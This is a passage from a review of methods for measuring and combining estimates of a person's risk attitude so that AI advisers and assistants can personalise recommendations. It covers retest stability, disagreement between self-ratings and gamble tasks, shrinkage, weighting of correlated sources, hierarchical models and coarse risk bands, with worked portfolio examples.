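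Five answers are enough because the remaining error costs the client little. After five, the estimate of her risk aversion is typically off by about 0.8. If her true value is 5, she should hold 42% in shares in the medium market state, and an adviser that estimates 5.8 gives her 36%. On the paper's figures, that mismatch costs her about $1 a month, while another question costs $30. In that market state, a second answer would repay its cost in roughly four months, and a sixth would take about eight years.

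The paper's general guarantee is far more demanding because it covers any pattern of mistakes and requires placing the parameter on exactly the right step of a scale with steps of 0.1. For this client, reaching 90% confidence could take up to about 12,000 questions. A developer who only needs a good portfolio doesn't need that much precision.

The simulated adviser also did better than a client who chose every portfolio herself at no cost, because it averaged out her mistakes. This result assumes that every departure from her average is a mistake. If she wanted fewer shares one month because she needed money to fix a leaking roof, that would count as a mistake too.

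Alsabah and colleagues suggest that self-driving taxis could use the same method to learn how much a rider minds an uncertain arrival time. Asking a rider would be relatively more expensive than asking an investor. Ten seconds of the rider's time at $29.51 an hour is worth 8 cents, which is 0.4% of a $20 fare, five times the investor's percentage.

### When frequent contact makes the estimate worse

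Once that adviser has asked its quota of questions, it never asks again, so it would miss a divorce or a new job. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, model a client whose risk aversion changes for personal reasons, which the adviser can learn about only by asking. They show that asking constantly can be a mistake if the client's answers overreact to recent returns.

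In their model, the parameter the client reports is

true γ × e^(−β × average monthly surprise since the last contact)

where the surprise is how far the market's return exceeded its expected value, and β measures how strongly she overreacts. Suppose β is 4 and the market beats expectations by 6 percentage points in a month, which is about one standard deviation. If the adviser asks every month, she reports 79% of her true γ. An adviser that sets her share holding in inverse proportion to γ moves it from 50% to 64%. After a month that fell short by 6 points, it would move it to 39%. If it had asked only once in the year, and the year's total surprise was the same 6 points, the monthly average would be half a point and her holding would go to 51%.

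Asking rarely has a drawback too, because the adviser keeps using an old answer after the user's attitude has changed. The paper's examples assume a 5% chance each month of a large personal change. The table uses the paper's approximate formula for the average gap between the holding the adviser chooses and the one that fits the user's true attitude, as a percentage of the latter.

| Time between contacts | Moderate overreaction (β = 2) | Strong overreaction (β = 4) |
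|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.2% | 18.4% |
| 2 months | 7.6% | 14.0% |
| 4 months | 8.1% | 12.4% |
| 12 months | 16.0% | 18.0% |

For the client who overreacts strongly, asking every four months is best, and asking every month is about as bad as asking once a year. Capponi and colleagues prove that a single interval minimises the gap as long as the client overreacts and her circumstances sometimes change. This interval is longer when she overreacts more or the market is more volatile, and shorter when her circumstances change more often or by more. On these figures, monthly contact would be best only if β were below about 0.55, meaning that she shifts her answer by less than about 3% after a 6-point surprise.

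The fixed timetable is also a favourable case, because clients who choose when to get in touch are more likely to do so after extreme returns, when their answers are least reliable. Some firms already limit how often clients can change their risk scores. The paper quotes the robo-adviser Wealthfront, which allows one change a month and encourages anyone who attempts more than three in a year to find another manager.

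These intervals come from a model with assumed parameters, and no clients took part. The paper sketches how a firm could estimate β from brokerage records, but doesn't do it. An adviser that knew a client's β could ask every month without harm, because it also sees the returns and could correct for the exaggeration. Without knowing β, it could still ask often but average several months of answers before changing the portfolio. It would also be better to ask after a job change or a house purchase than after a crash.

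The advisers in the two robo-adviser models also interpret a client's answer differently. Capponi and colleagues treat the effect of recent returns as a bias, and count only changes that follow the wider economy, age or personal events as genuine. Alsabah and colleagues let the client's true risk aversion differ between market states, and their adviser would follow it. When a client asks to hold fewer shares after a bad quarter, the first adviser discounts the request and the second adopts it. An adviser can't tell from her answer alone which response is right, because she may be frightened or may now have less money she can afford to lose.

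A passenger who has just spent a night stranded at an airport may ask a travel assistant for the longest layover available. If the assistant stores that answer as her risk attitude and doesn't ask again for a year, it will keep recommending long layovers even if she becomes willing to accept shorter ones.

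## How far the measures agree and how stable they are

Storing a user's answer for a year makes sense only if she would give much the same answer again. Since few apps use more than one method, a developer also needs to know whether another method would have given a similar result. Researchers who have tested the methods on the same people find that self-ratings are fairly stable, that choices between gambles are much less stable, and that the two barely agree. They disagree about the reason, which affects whether a system can use what it has learned about a user's attitude to travel risks when advising her on savings.

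### Asking the same person again

To measure stability, researchers question the same people twice and correlate the two sets of answers. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 means that the earlier answers don't help predict the later ones.

In the largest comparison, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 long-running surveys that used 358 measures on 579,114 people. They sorted the measures into self-ratings ("propensity"), reports of how often people do risky things ("frequency"), and gambles and similar tasks ("behavioural"). For each type they estimated reliability, which here means the share of the differences between people that isn't random error.

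| Type of measure | Average reliability | Least reliable domain | Most reliable domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | 0.61 | work, 0.52 | recreation, 0.66 |
| Reported habits | 0.60 | ethics, 0.18 | smoking, 0.91 |
| Gambles and similar tasks | 0.25 | insurance, 0.21 | investment, 0.33 |

Suppose an app uses self-ratings to divide its users into a bolder half and a more cautious half. If scores follow a bell curve, a user placed in the bolder half has about a 71% chance of being placed there again when the app repeats the question immediately. If the app uses gambles instead, the chance is about 58%, close to the 50% expected from random assignment.

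The figure for gambles rests on only 1,674 of the 74,264 retest correlations. Measures with several questions were considerably more reliable than single questions, so a longer series of gambles should be more reliable than a short one. Smoking reports are reliable, but that doesn't make smoking a good measure of risk attitude. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that habits also depend on addiction and opportunity; for example, a person without a car can't drive dangerously.

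Retest correlations fall substantially as the gap between the two interviews grows, especially for self-ratings and habits. Correlations for gambles are low even at short gaps, so they have less room to fall. Self-ratings are most stable in middle age and less stable among the young and the old, so a 25-year-old's answer to a robo-adviser is likely to go out of date sooner than a 45-year-old's. Stability hardly differs between men and women.

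### Comparing one measure with another

Bagaïni and colleagues also correlated different measures taken by the same people. The average correlation over 65,432 pairs was 0.17. It was 0.41 among self-ratings, 0.21 among habits and 0.20 among gambles. Between measures of different types, such as a self-rating and a gamble, the average was about 0.1 or less.

Most of these surveys included only a few measures. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures to each of 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, in day-long sessions. They looked for a general factor of risk preference, like the one psychologists find in intelligence tests. Their model split the variation in each measure into a part that all the measures could share, a part shared only by a cluster of related measures, and a remainder.

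Frey and colleagues found a general factor that accounted for about 19% of all the variation. Seven narrower factors, for areas such as health, finance and driving, accounted for another 12%. Similar models in intelligence research explain about 50%. The general factor explained variation in many of the self-ratings and habits but almost none in the gambles and other tasks. When they kept only the 13 measures that fitted the model best, no tasks remained.

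A subsample of 109 people repeated everything six months later, and the general factor had a retest correlation of 0.85. Averaging many answers cancels some of the noise, which helps to explain this. Frey and colleagues argue that averaging can't fully explain it, because combining several gambles into one factor did not improve stability much.

The table converts each correlation into the chance that a person in the bolder half on one measure is also in the bolder half on the other, again assuming bell curves. If the two measures were unrelated, the chance would be 50%.

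| Comparison | Correlation | Chance of the same half |
|---|---|---|
| General factor, six months apart (Frey and colleagues) | 0.85 | 82% |
| Same self-rating, six months apart (Frey and colleagues) | 0.68 | 74% |
| Same task, six months apart (Frey and colleagues) | 0.46 | 65% |
| Two different self-ratings (Bagaïni and colleagues) | 0.41 | 63% |
| Two different tasks (Bagaïni and colleagues) | 0.20 | 56% |
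| A self-rating and a task (Frey and colleagues) | 0.06 | 52% |

### Levels, ranks and parameters

In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) tested whether gambles seem to disagree only because researchers compare them in the wrong way. They took six tasks that the same 1,507 people had done for real money and compared them by level of caution, by rank and by the parameters of prospect theory.

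The share of participants who were risk averse, meaning more cautious than someone who cares only about average earnings, varied widely between tasks. It was 100% in a task where participants pumped up a virtual balloon, earning more with each pump but losing everything if it burst. It was 76% on Holt and Laury's price list and 21% in a card game where each card turned over added to the winnings until a loss card ended the round. Only 13% of participants were risk averse in all six tasks, and that figure was still 9% when the researchers shuffled each task's results among participants at random.

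People also ranked differently from one task to another. Such shifts alone need not cause this, just as a harder exam can lower everyone's score without changing their order. The rank correlations between tasks were only 0.06 to 0.34, so someone among the least cautious in one task could rank almost anywhere in another.

For three of the tasks, Pedroni and colleagues also estimated how much more each person weighed losses than gains, how sensitive they were to amounts and how they distorted probabilities. The rank correlations of these parameters between tasks were 0.12 at most. The typical weight on losses was 1.36 and 1.64 in the two lottery tasks but 0.43 in the card game. If value were proportional to money, a person with these weights would want a prize of at least $136 or $164 before risking $100 on a coin toss in the lottery tasks, but would accept $43 in the card game. The same theory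 fitted best in all three tasks for only 17% of participants. A developer who finds that a user's answers to one questionnaire fit prospect theory may therefore have learned only how she answers that questionnaire.

### The same people, different values of γ

Correlations can also make measures look more consistent than they are. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, give an example with a task in which participants choose how many of 100 boxes to open. They earn money for each box they open but get nothing if one of them contains a hidden bomb, so a risk-neutral person opens 50. Suppose half the participants open 60 boxes and choose the third-safest gamble from an ordered menu, and the other half open 70 and choose the fourth-safest. The two measures correlate perfectly, yet everyone is risk seeking with the boxes and risk averse on the menu. A system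 that has to pick a portfolio needs to know how much risk a user will accept, as well as how that user ranks against others.

Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students the bomb task, an ordered menu, a price list and a list of certain sums. They counted two tasks as agreeing if the ranges of γ implied by a student's answers overlapped. On average, the ranges overlapped in 2.8 of the six possible pairs of tasks, compared with 1.3 for simulated students who chose at random. The typical γ was 0.39 on the menu and 0.84 on the list of certain sums.

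Pension savers' answers were even less consistent. Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2022), in *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample*, surveyed 1,601 members (average age 59) of the Dutch construction industry's pension fund. Members chose one pension from a menu of four, then made five choices between a safer and a riskier pension, each adapted to their earlier answers. Finally, they divided €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment at various interest rates. The amounts were large and realistic, though hypothetical.

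| Method | Median γ | Share of savings to hold in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Menu of four pensions | 3.11 | 63% |
| Five adaptive choices | 5.55 | 35% |
| Dividing money over time | 0.23 | 100% |

The last column uses the formula from the section on past behaviour, assuming a 5% equity premium and 16% volatility. A fund could put the median member almost entirely in shares or mostly out of them, depending on which one of these methods it relied on.

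The lowest estimate deserves the least weight because both payments in that task were certain. It is based on how evenly people spread money over time, which the standard formula links to risk aversion, though the two may not be linked in people's actual preferences. Its rank correlation with each of the other measures was 0.01. The two pension gambles ranked members more similarly, with a correlation of 0.46, but their estimates of γ were still far apart.

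### Stated risk and actual portfolios

Financial advisers use questionnaire scores to choose portfolios, so their records should show whether clients invest as they say they want to. Thompson, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Financial Advice*, examined 50,980 accounts held by 27,644 clients of a Canadian investment dealer in 2019. Advisers had converted each client's score into a target split across five risk categories. Using one fund to represent each category, the researchers estimated the value-at-risk of both the target and the actual holdings, meaning the loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time.

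The median value-at-risk was 12.2% for the targets and 10.9% for the holdings, and 86.7% of accounts were at or below their stated level of risk. CFA Institute (2017) summarises a study of 2,374 clients of an Italian bank and reports that their self-assessed risk tolerance often did not match their portfolios.

The Canadian clients' portfolios don't show that the clients were more cautious than they said, because they could trade only through their advisers. Thompson and colleagues note that advisers find it easier to defend a portfolio with too little risk than one with too much. Advisers seem to have treated the questionnaire as an upper limit on risk. They rarely adjusted a portfolio after the client's stated tolerance changed, or updated the stated tolerance after the portfolio changed significantly. A robo-adviser that learned from these accounts would pick up the advisers' caution along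 with the clients' attitudes.

### Why the measures disagree

Everyone may have a stable risk attitude that noise hides. Noise lowers correlations, so two tasks that measured exactly the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.25, would correlate at only 0.25. Researchers can estimate the correlation without noise by dividing the observed correlation by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities. For Frey and colleagues' average self-rating and average task, this gives 0.06 / √(0.68 × 0.46), or about 0.11. They applied the correction to each pair of measures, and the gap between self-ratings and tasks remained.

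Bokern and colleagues used pairs of similar measurements to correct for noise in a large sample of the Dutch population. The errors in each pair should be unrelated, so whatever the two measurements have in common is more likely to reflect the person's attitude. The correction raised the agreement between methods but left clear differences between stated and revealed preferences.

Repeating the questions for two weeks had a similar result. *External Validity of Risk Elicitation* (Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues, 2025) followed 161 people who did gambles one day and questionnaires the next, and listed each evening the risks they had taken or avoided. Averaging each person's answers made them far more stable, but only slightly improved how well the measures agreed with each other and predicted what people listed in the evenings. Noise therefore explains much of why gambles give different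 results from one week to the next, but little of why they disagree with self-ratings. Bagaïni and colleagues' data support this, since the measures' reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed.

These corrections remove only errors that vary from one occasion to another. A person who misreads a question the same way every time will look perfectly reliable, so misunderstanding is a separate explanation for disagreement between the measures, and the one Goossens and colleagues favour. They simulated 10,000 savers, each with a fixed γ, and scored them from 0 to 2 by how often the menu agreed with the other two methods. The average score was 1.97 when savers always followed their γ, 0.90 when half chose at random, and 0.49 when all did. The real members scored 0.63. On a second test, which compared members' rankings, simulations with half the savers choosing at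 random matched the real data almost exactly.

The simulation shows that confusion could produce the pattern, but not that it did, because a saver who really wants different things from different tasks would look just as inconsistent. Members with white-collar jobs and higher incomes were more consistent, which fits the confusion account if they found the questions easier. But members who took longer over the survey were no more consistent than the rest. Among the students Holzmeister and Stefan studied, neither skill with numbers nor understanding of the tasks was related to consistency. Students are a poor guide to pension savers, though, and confusion probably matters more in an app for the general public.

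Pedroni and colleagues suggest instead that people construct their preferences when asked. On this view, a person has no settled attitude to an unfamiliar gamble and works out an answer from whatever the task makes prominent. The balloon task draws attention to the burst, and the card game to the next gain. This would explain, better than random answers alone, why nearly everyone shifted in the same direction, bolder or more cautious, when the task changed.

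Holzmeister and Stefan had students rate how risky their own choice had been after each task. Students rated their choices riskiest in the tasks that gave the lowest estimates of γ, so they apparently knew that they were taking more risk in some tasks than in others. Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that researchers shouldn't simply call such choices inconsistent. They also cite an experiment in which only about 13% of participants wanted to change their decisions when given the chance. However, people who knowingly take a risk in an experiment wouldn't necessarily take it with their savings.

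The construction account fits self-ratings less well, because they are fairly stable and agree with one another. Frey and colleagues suggest that self-ratings stay steady because people draw on memories when they rate themselves, whereas they have no such memories to draw on when they choose between gambles.

Measures may also disagree because a person has different attitudes in different parts of life. In Bagaïni and colleagues' data, the strongest predictor of agreement between two measures was whether they covered the same domain, which explained 11.2% of the variation in the correlations. Whether they were of the same type explained 7.5%. Frey and colleagues' separate factors for health, money and driving also suggest that attitudes vary by domain. But domains can't explain why different gambles give inconsistent results, since Pedroni and colleagues' tasks all involved money and had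 no story attached. Students who thought of two tasks as belonging to the same domain, such as investment or insurance, were also no more consistent across them.

Differences between domains best explain why self-ratings diverge from one another. The best explanation for why gambles diverge is that people construct their preferences as they answer, and that some users are confused.

### From travel to investment

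Suppose an assistant has booked a user's flights for two years, and she now asks it to invest her savings. The risk parameter it has from her bookings measures her dislike of losing hours. The value of 0.044 per hour that could explain an early arrival at the airport has no equivalent in dollars. At most, the assistant can carry over her rank among its users, for instance that she is more cautious than 80% of them.

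How much this reveals about her investments depends on the correlation between the two domains. Dohmen and colleagues found correlations of about 0.5 between self-ratings in different domains. With a correlation of 0.5, the best guess is that she is more cautious than about 66% of investors, with a 31% chance that she is bolder than average. But bookings and portfolios are not self-ratings. If they agree only as well as measures of different types usually do, with a correlation of 0.1, the best guess is that she is more cautious than 53% of investors, and the chance that she is bolder than average rises to 47%.

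*Do Measures of Risk Attitude in the Laboratory Predict Behavior Under Risk* reports that measures of risk attitude were related to people's financial decisions in the laboratory, where the simpler measures did better than the most complex ones. They were not related to the financial, health and job risks that the same people took outside the laboratory. An assistant that has measured γ with gambles about small sums should be wary of using it even for other decisions about money, such as investments.

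Asking a user how much risk she would take with money takes a few seconds, and guessing wrong can be expensive. Suppose the assistant sees that she books tight connections and assumes a γ of 2 for her savings, when her answers about money would have implied 5. With the figures used for the pension savers, it would put 98% of her money in shares instead of 39%. By her own preferences, that is as bad as losing about 2.2% of her savings every year, or $440 a year on $20,000.

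The stable general factor gives some reason to use her travel record as a first guess until she answers. But Frey and colleagues extracted that factor from dozens of ratings and reported habits, and none of their measures recorded the flights a person had booked.

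## Combining several sources into one estimate

A developer learns little about a user's savings from her flight bookings, but the bookings may still add useful information to a questionnaire answer and her portfolio. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest combining what a system observes with what the user tells it, and treating population averages as a default to improve on. Each source should count in proportion to how precisely it measures her attitude to risk. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to find out how precise each source is and whether two sources are wrong for the same reason.

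### Pulling an answer towards the average

Suppose a user ticks 8 on a 0–10 scale on which the average answer is 5, and the scale has a reliability of 0.6, so 60% of the variation between people is not random error. The best estimate of her usual answer is not 8 but

5 + 0.6 × (8 − 5) = 6.8

If everyone who ticked 8 answered again, their average would be about 6.8. Some would tick 8 on any day, but those who usually tick 6 or 7 and happened to answer high outnumber those who usually tick 9 or 10 and happened to answer low, because more people are near the middle of the scale. Adjusting the estimate from 8 to 6.8 is called shrinkage. With a reliability of 0.25, which is typical of gamble tasks, the 8 would shrink to about 5.8.

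*Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses* (Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro, 2008) applied shrinkage to a survey of more than 11,000 older Americans. Participants imagined choosing between a job that guaranteed their current income for life and one with an even chance of doubling it or cutting it by a stated fraction. Of the 693 who answered in both 1992 and 1994, almost half fell into a different category the second time. The paper's estimates imply that a single answer has a reliability of only about 0.18. The table shows how this affects γ.

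| Largest income cut she would risk | γ if she means it exactly | γ after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a tenth | above 7.7 | 10.4 |
| A tenth | 3.7 to 7.7 | 7.6 |
| A fifth | 2.0 to 3.7 | 6.7 |
| A third | 1.0 to 2.0 | 6.0 |
| A half | 0.3 to 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Three-quarters | below 0.3 | 4.0 |

If someone says she would risk losing three-quarters of her income for life, her answer, taken literally, implies a γ close to zero, and an adviser acting on it would put all her savings in shares. The shrunken estimate of 4.0 still makes her the most risk-tolerant in the table, but not by much. More answers from the same person reduce the shrinkage. Estimated risk tolerance (the inverse of γ) ranges from 0.15 to 0.39 across the categories with one answer, and from 0.09 to 0.73 with repeated answers.

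The method treats every change between surveys as error. If some people really became more cautious in two years, it shrinks their answers too much.

### Weighing three sources

Suppose an investment adviser has three sources on the same client: a prior, which is what it assumes about any client before asking, a self-report converted into γ, and her past holdings. Each source's precision is one divided by the square of its standard deviation, and its weight is its share of the total precision.

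| Source | Points to a γ of | Standard deviation | Precision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population prior | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 17% |
| Self-report | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 17% |
| Past holdings | 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 67% |

The weighted average is 5.0. The total precision is 1.5, so the standard deviation of the average is 1/√1.5, or about 0.8, which is smaller than that of any single source. Shrinkage is the same calculation with only a prior and one answer.

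The 0.8 depends only on the assumed precisions, so it would be the same if all three sources had pointed to 5, although the adviser would then have much better reason to trust the result. The self-report and the holdings are 4 apart. If the standard deviations are right, a gap that large should arise by chance only about one time in 14, so the adviser should look for an explanation before averaging them. Perhaps the user never changed a cautious default portfolio, or expects shares to do badly.

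### Sources that share an error

The calculation also assumes that the errors in the sources are unrelated. Suppose the adviser has four quarterly statements instead of one, each implying a γ of 6 with a standard deviation of 1. If it counts them as four sources, its estimate rises to 5.7 and the standard deviation falls to 0.5. But if the client never logged in that year, the four statements contain no more information than one. The real standard deviation of that estimate is then about 0.9, nearly twice what the adviser calculated.

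Repeated answers can share an error too. If each answer has an error with a standard deviation of 2, and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, then averaging n answers gives a standard deviation of

2 × √(0.5 + 0.5/n)

Ten answers reduce the standard error to 1.5, and no number of answers can reduce it below 1.4. An adviser that assumed independent errors would report a standard error of 0.6 after ten answers.

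Market moods are a likely cause of shared error in questionnaires and portfolios, because they affect both what investors say and what they hold. In the model by Capponi and colleagues, clients overstate their caution after bad months in the market. *Risk Preferences and Efficiency of Household Portfolios* (2020) calculated risk aversion (γ) from investors' holdings and found that it rose with the VIX, an index of expected market volatility. In a nervous month, a client may therefore look cautious in both a questionnaire and a portfolio when both mostly reflect market conditions.

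If the errors in the self-report and the holdings in the worked example had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the self-report would be zero. The self-report is the noisier of the two, and the error it shares with the holdings would exactly offset the information it adds. The estimate would be 5.6, with a standard deviation of 0.9. A firm can measure this correlation if enough of its clients have supplied both sources several times. A firm without such data would do better to collect evidence in different months than to collect more of it at once.

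### Correcting holdings with a survey

In their review of robo-advisers, Wang and Wong describe a method that infers risk aversion from past portfolios and then uses client surveys to reduce the bias. The paper they cite, Haoran Wang and Shi Yu's *Robo-Advising: Enhancing Investment with Inverse Optimization and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), makes the same inference but uses no survey. It presents the reduced need for clients' subjective answers as an advantage.

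Wang and Yu, who worked at the fund manager Vanguard, tried to learn an investor's risk tolerance and expected returns together. The equations for the best portfolio contain only the product of the two, so the algorithm alternates between solving for expected returns with risk tolerance fixed and solving for risk tolerance with expected returns fixed. The results depended on the starting guess for risk tolerance, as one would expect, since an investor with high risk tolerance and low expected returns can hold the same portfolio as one with low risk tolerance and high expected returns.

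Rules on client data also kept Wang and Yu from using real clients, so they treated the S&P 500 index as the client. A second algorithm traded towards the expected return that the first had inferred, and it beat the index from 2016 to 2021. This result doesn't test the inferred risk attitude, because an index has no risk attitude to compare it with. Some of the winning strategies also ended up holding every stock in equal amounts, which an adviser could do without knowing anything about the client.

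A survey could supply the client's own forecast, which the holdings lack. *Heterogeneity in Expectations, Risk Tolerance, and Household Stock Shares* (Ameriks, Kézdi and colleagues, 2020) reports both forecasts and holdings for 4,414 Vanguard clients aged 55 or over. Clients chose between a guaranteed level of spending and an even chance of doubling it or losing part of it. They also gave their expected return on shares, the chance that the market would rise, and the chance that it would rise by at least 20%. After correcting for noise in the answers, the researchers estimated that a quarter of clients expected returns of 2% or less and another quarter expected 10% or more.

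The researchers then compared the corrected estimates with the clients' actual holdings. More risk-tolerant and more optimistic clients held more in shares, and the effects were in the right proportion to one another, but they were only about 5% of the size that theory predicts. By the standard formula, a client whose risk tolerance is 10% above average should hold 10% more in shares, but the actual difference was about 0.3%. Risk tolerance, expected return and perceived volatility together explained about 2% of the differences in holdings. Even clients who expected shares to lose money kept substantial amounts in them.

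This suggests that the worked example gave holdings too much weight, at two-thirds. If seeing a client's portfolio reduces the variance of the adviser's estimate of her γ by 2%, the standard deviation for holdings should be about 14 instead of 1. The combined estimate then falls from 5.0 to 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

Ameriks and colleagues argue that the remaining survey error would have to be extremely large to explain the gap between clients' portfolios and their survey answers. However, they estimated the error by comparing two similar questions in the same survey, so anything that affected both answers, such as a misreading or a bad mood, counted as a true preference. Kimball and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their repeats were years apart and real changes counted as noise. Neither correction settles how much to trust a portfolio, but a firm that gives it most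 of the weight is relying on an assumption that these clients' behaviour does not support.

### Population, person and domain

A developer who asks a user several questions about travel and money needs a rule for how much an answer about one should affect the estimate for the other. Hierarchical models provide this rule by describing attitudes in layers. Each person's general willingness to take risks varies around the population average, her attitude in each domain varies around her general willingness, and each answer varies around her attitude in that domain.

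For example, suppose the average is 5 on the 0–10 scale, people's general willingness to take risks has a standard deviation of 1.5, their willingness in each domain varies around that general level with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the random error has a variance of 3. Each answer then has a reliability of 0.6, and a person's true attitudes in any two domains correlate at 0.5. The table shows the resulting estimate of a user's attitude to financial risk.

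| What she has answered | Estimate for money | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 8 on travel | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| 3 on money | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 8 on travel and 3 on money | 4.3 | 1.3 |

The travel answer moves the estimate by less than a point and barely reduces the uncertainty. A single question about money has a much larger effect, and once she has answered it, the travel answer adds almost no precision.

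With many users, the developer can estimate the spread of each layer from the data instead of guessing it. If domains are nearly unrelated, the model stops sharing information between them. Developers can also add layers, such as one for families. *Risk Preferences in the PSID*, a study of a long-running American household survey, reports that risk attitudes are fairly strongly correlated between parents and children, and especially between siblings and between spouses. An adviser could use one spouse's answers as a starting point for the other's, though the other might reasonably object.

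These models are least accurate for unusual users. Someone who ticks 10 and really is that risk-seeking gets an estimate of, say, 8, because most people who tick 10 are less risk-seeking than that, and she has to answer more questions to raise it. The usual versions also use the same error variance for everyone, so a confused user's answers count as much as a careful user's.

### Population data as a starting point

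The developer still has to choose the average at the top. An obvious source is the Global Preferences Survey, which covers 80,000 people in 76 countries (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*). It measures risk attitude with a self-rating and a staircase of gambles, weighted roughly equally. If both measured one trait with the average reliabilities from the previous section, the self-rating should get about three times the weight of the gambles. Equal weights make more sense if the gambles capture something that self-ratings miss.

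Falk and colleagues found large differences between countries but even larger ones within them, so a user's country doesn't narrow the range much. The best prior also depends on who uses the product. Kimball and colleagues estimate a median γ of 6.3 among older Americans in general, while a Vanguard client with average risk tolerance has a γ of about 2.9 in the later study. A firm should probably replace a published prior with its own clients' answers once it has a few hundred.

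A developer could go further and give women, older people or the less educated their own starting points. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that stereotyping people may fail to treat them as individuals, and that the errors may distribute advantages unevenly because the averages don't fit everyone. Suppose a firm starts women at a γ of 4.5 and men at 3.5. Until they answer questions, women hold 43% in shares and men 56%. With a 5% equity premium, women's expected return is about 0.6 percentage points a year lower.

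Defenders of demographic defaults can reply that every default is an average, and that a single average for everybody will tend to be too bold for one group and too cautious for the other. They can also say that the default fades as the user answers questions, but it fades slowly. Suppose a firm builds the German survey's 0.6-point gap between men and women into its starting points, and a man and a woman both tick 8. At a reliability of 0.6, their estimates still differ by about a quarter of a point, so they get different advice despite giving the same answer.

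The stronger argument against demographic defaults is that they barely improve the estimate. With a gap of 0.6 points and a standard deviation of about 2.5, a randomly chosen woman would rate herself more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen man about 43% of the time. Knowing a user's sex reduces the variance of the estimate by less than 2%, while asking one question reduces it by 60%. Falk and colleagues also found that the links between risk attitudes and age, sex and cognitive ability partly depend on the country, so a rule taken from German data may be wrong elsewhere. A developer who gives everyone the same starting point and asks a question loses almost no accuracy.

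### Acting on an uncertain γ

With a 5% premium and 16% volatility, the portfolio formula gives a holding of 39% in shares when γ is 5. The adviser isn't sure that her γ is 5, so it could either put the average γ into the formula or calculate the best holding for each possible γ and average those holdings. The results differ because the holding is proportional to 1/γ.

Suppose her γ is equally likely to be 2.5 or 7.5. Her best holding is then 78% or 26%, which averages 52%, while the average γ of 5 gives 39%. Under mean-variance preferences, the cost of a wrong holding is

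(γ/2) × variance × (actual holding − best holding)²

The same gap therefore hurts a cautious person more than a bold one, so the adviser should lean towards the cautious possibility. On savings of $20,000, holding 52% costs her an average of $87 a year, while holding 39% costs $65. In general, the average γ gives the lowest expected cost under these preferences.

When the estimate of γ is 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the choice of method hardly matters, since the two methods give holdings of 39% and 40%. With a standard deviation of 2, they give 39% and about 45%. The gap is larger for a client who has not answered any questions. Kimball and colleagues estimate an average γ of 8.2 in their population, but an average risk tolerance of 0.206, which corresponds to a γ of 4.9. A new client would hold 24% based on the first figure and 40% based on the second.

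If the average γ is 5, the cost formula implies that uncertainty with a standard deviation of 2 costs the client about $31 a year on $20,000. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.8 lowers that cost to about $5, which is the most that further questions could then save her. The adviser's forecast matters at least as much, because lowering the premium from 5% to 4% moves the recommendation from 39% to 31%.

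### Five bands instead of a number

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose a much coarser method, in which the system asks the general risk question once, sorts the user into one of five classes, and gives her a ready-made agent for that class.

| Answer | Class | Arrival before an international flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
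| 4–6 | Default | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

The developer labels the available actions from extremely safe to extremely risky, using expert judgement or data. The most cautious agent might, for instance, judge every option by its worst 5% of outcomes. Each agent can adjust to its user by watching what she books or by asking her whether her last layover was too long. If her behaviour differs greatly from her answer, the system can move her to another class. What an agent learns about her investments does not affect its advice on health.

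Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that people judge complicated odds badly, so fine-grained questions produce false precision and tire the user. They predict that matching people to ready-made classes may outperform methods that rely on learning alone.

Portfolio calculations mostly support using coarse categories. Suppose the five agents assume a γ of 2, 3, 4.5, 7 and 10, and the system knows each client's γ exactly but must give her the closest agent. For a client with a γ between 2 and 10, the rounding costs at most about $16 a year on $20,000, half the cost of not knowing her γ to within 2. With measurement that imprecise, finer categories would mainly reflect noise. They would also be useless when there are few portfolios to choose from. With Charles Schwab's three portfolios, the conservative one suits anyone whose γ is above about 2.5, so an estimate of 5.0 with a standard deviation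 of 0.8 leads to the same advice as the label "cautious".

Confining learning to one domain also loses little, since the travel answer in the hierarchical example barely changed the estimate about money. But the proposal is inconsistent in starting every domain from one general question, and in the German survey domain-specific questions predicted behaviour better. Five bands for each domain, based on a question about that domain, would take a few more seconds and fit better.

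The bands should also be based on scores shrunk toward the average. On a scale with an average of 5 and a reliability of 0.6, someone who ticks 10 has an estimated score of 8, and someone who ticks 0 has an estimated score of 2. One answer is therefore not enough evidence to give anyone either extreme agent. A user who ticks 7 has an estimated score of 6.2 and belongs in the default class.

Finer estimates are better than bands when the evidence is good or the stakes are high. A client with $2 million could lose $1,600 a year to the same rounding that costs a small saver $16. If a system has hundreds of a user's comparable choices on record, it can estimate her risk attitude more precisely than a band allows. Fixed cut-offs also magnify small changes. A user whose answer slips from 4 to 3 is told to arrive at the airport an hour earlier, where a continuous estimate would change the advice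 by perhaps twenty minutes. But bands let a developer test five agents thoroughly before release, and let a user see which one she has and ask for another.

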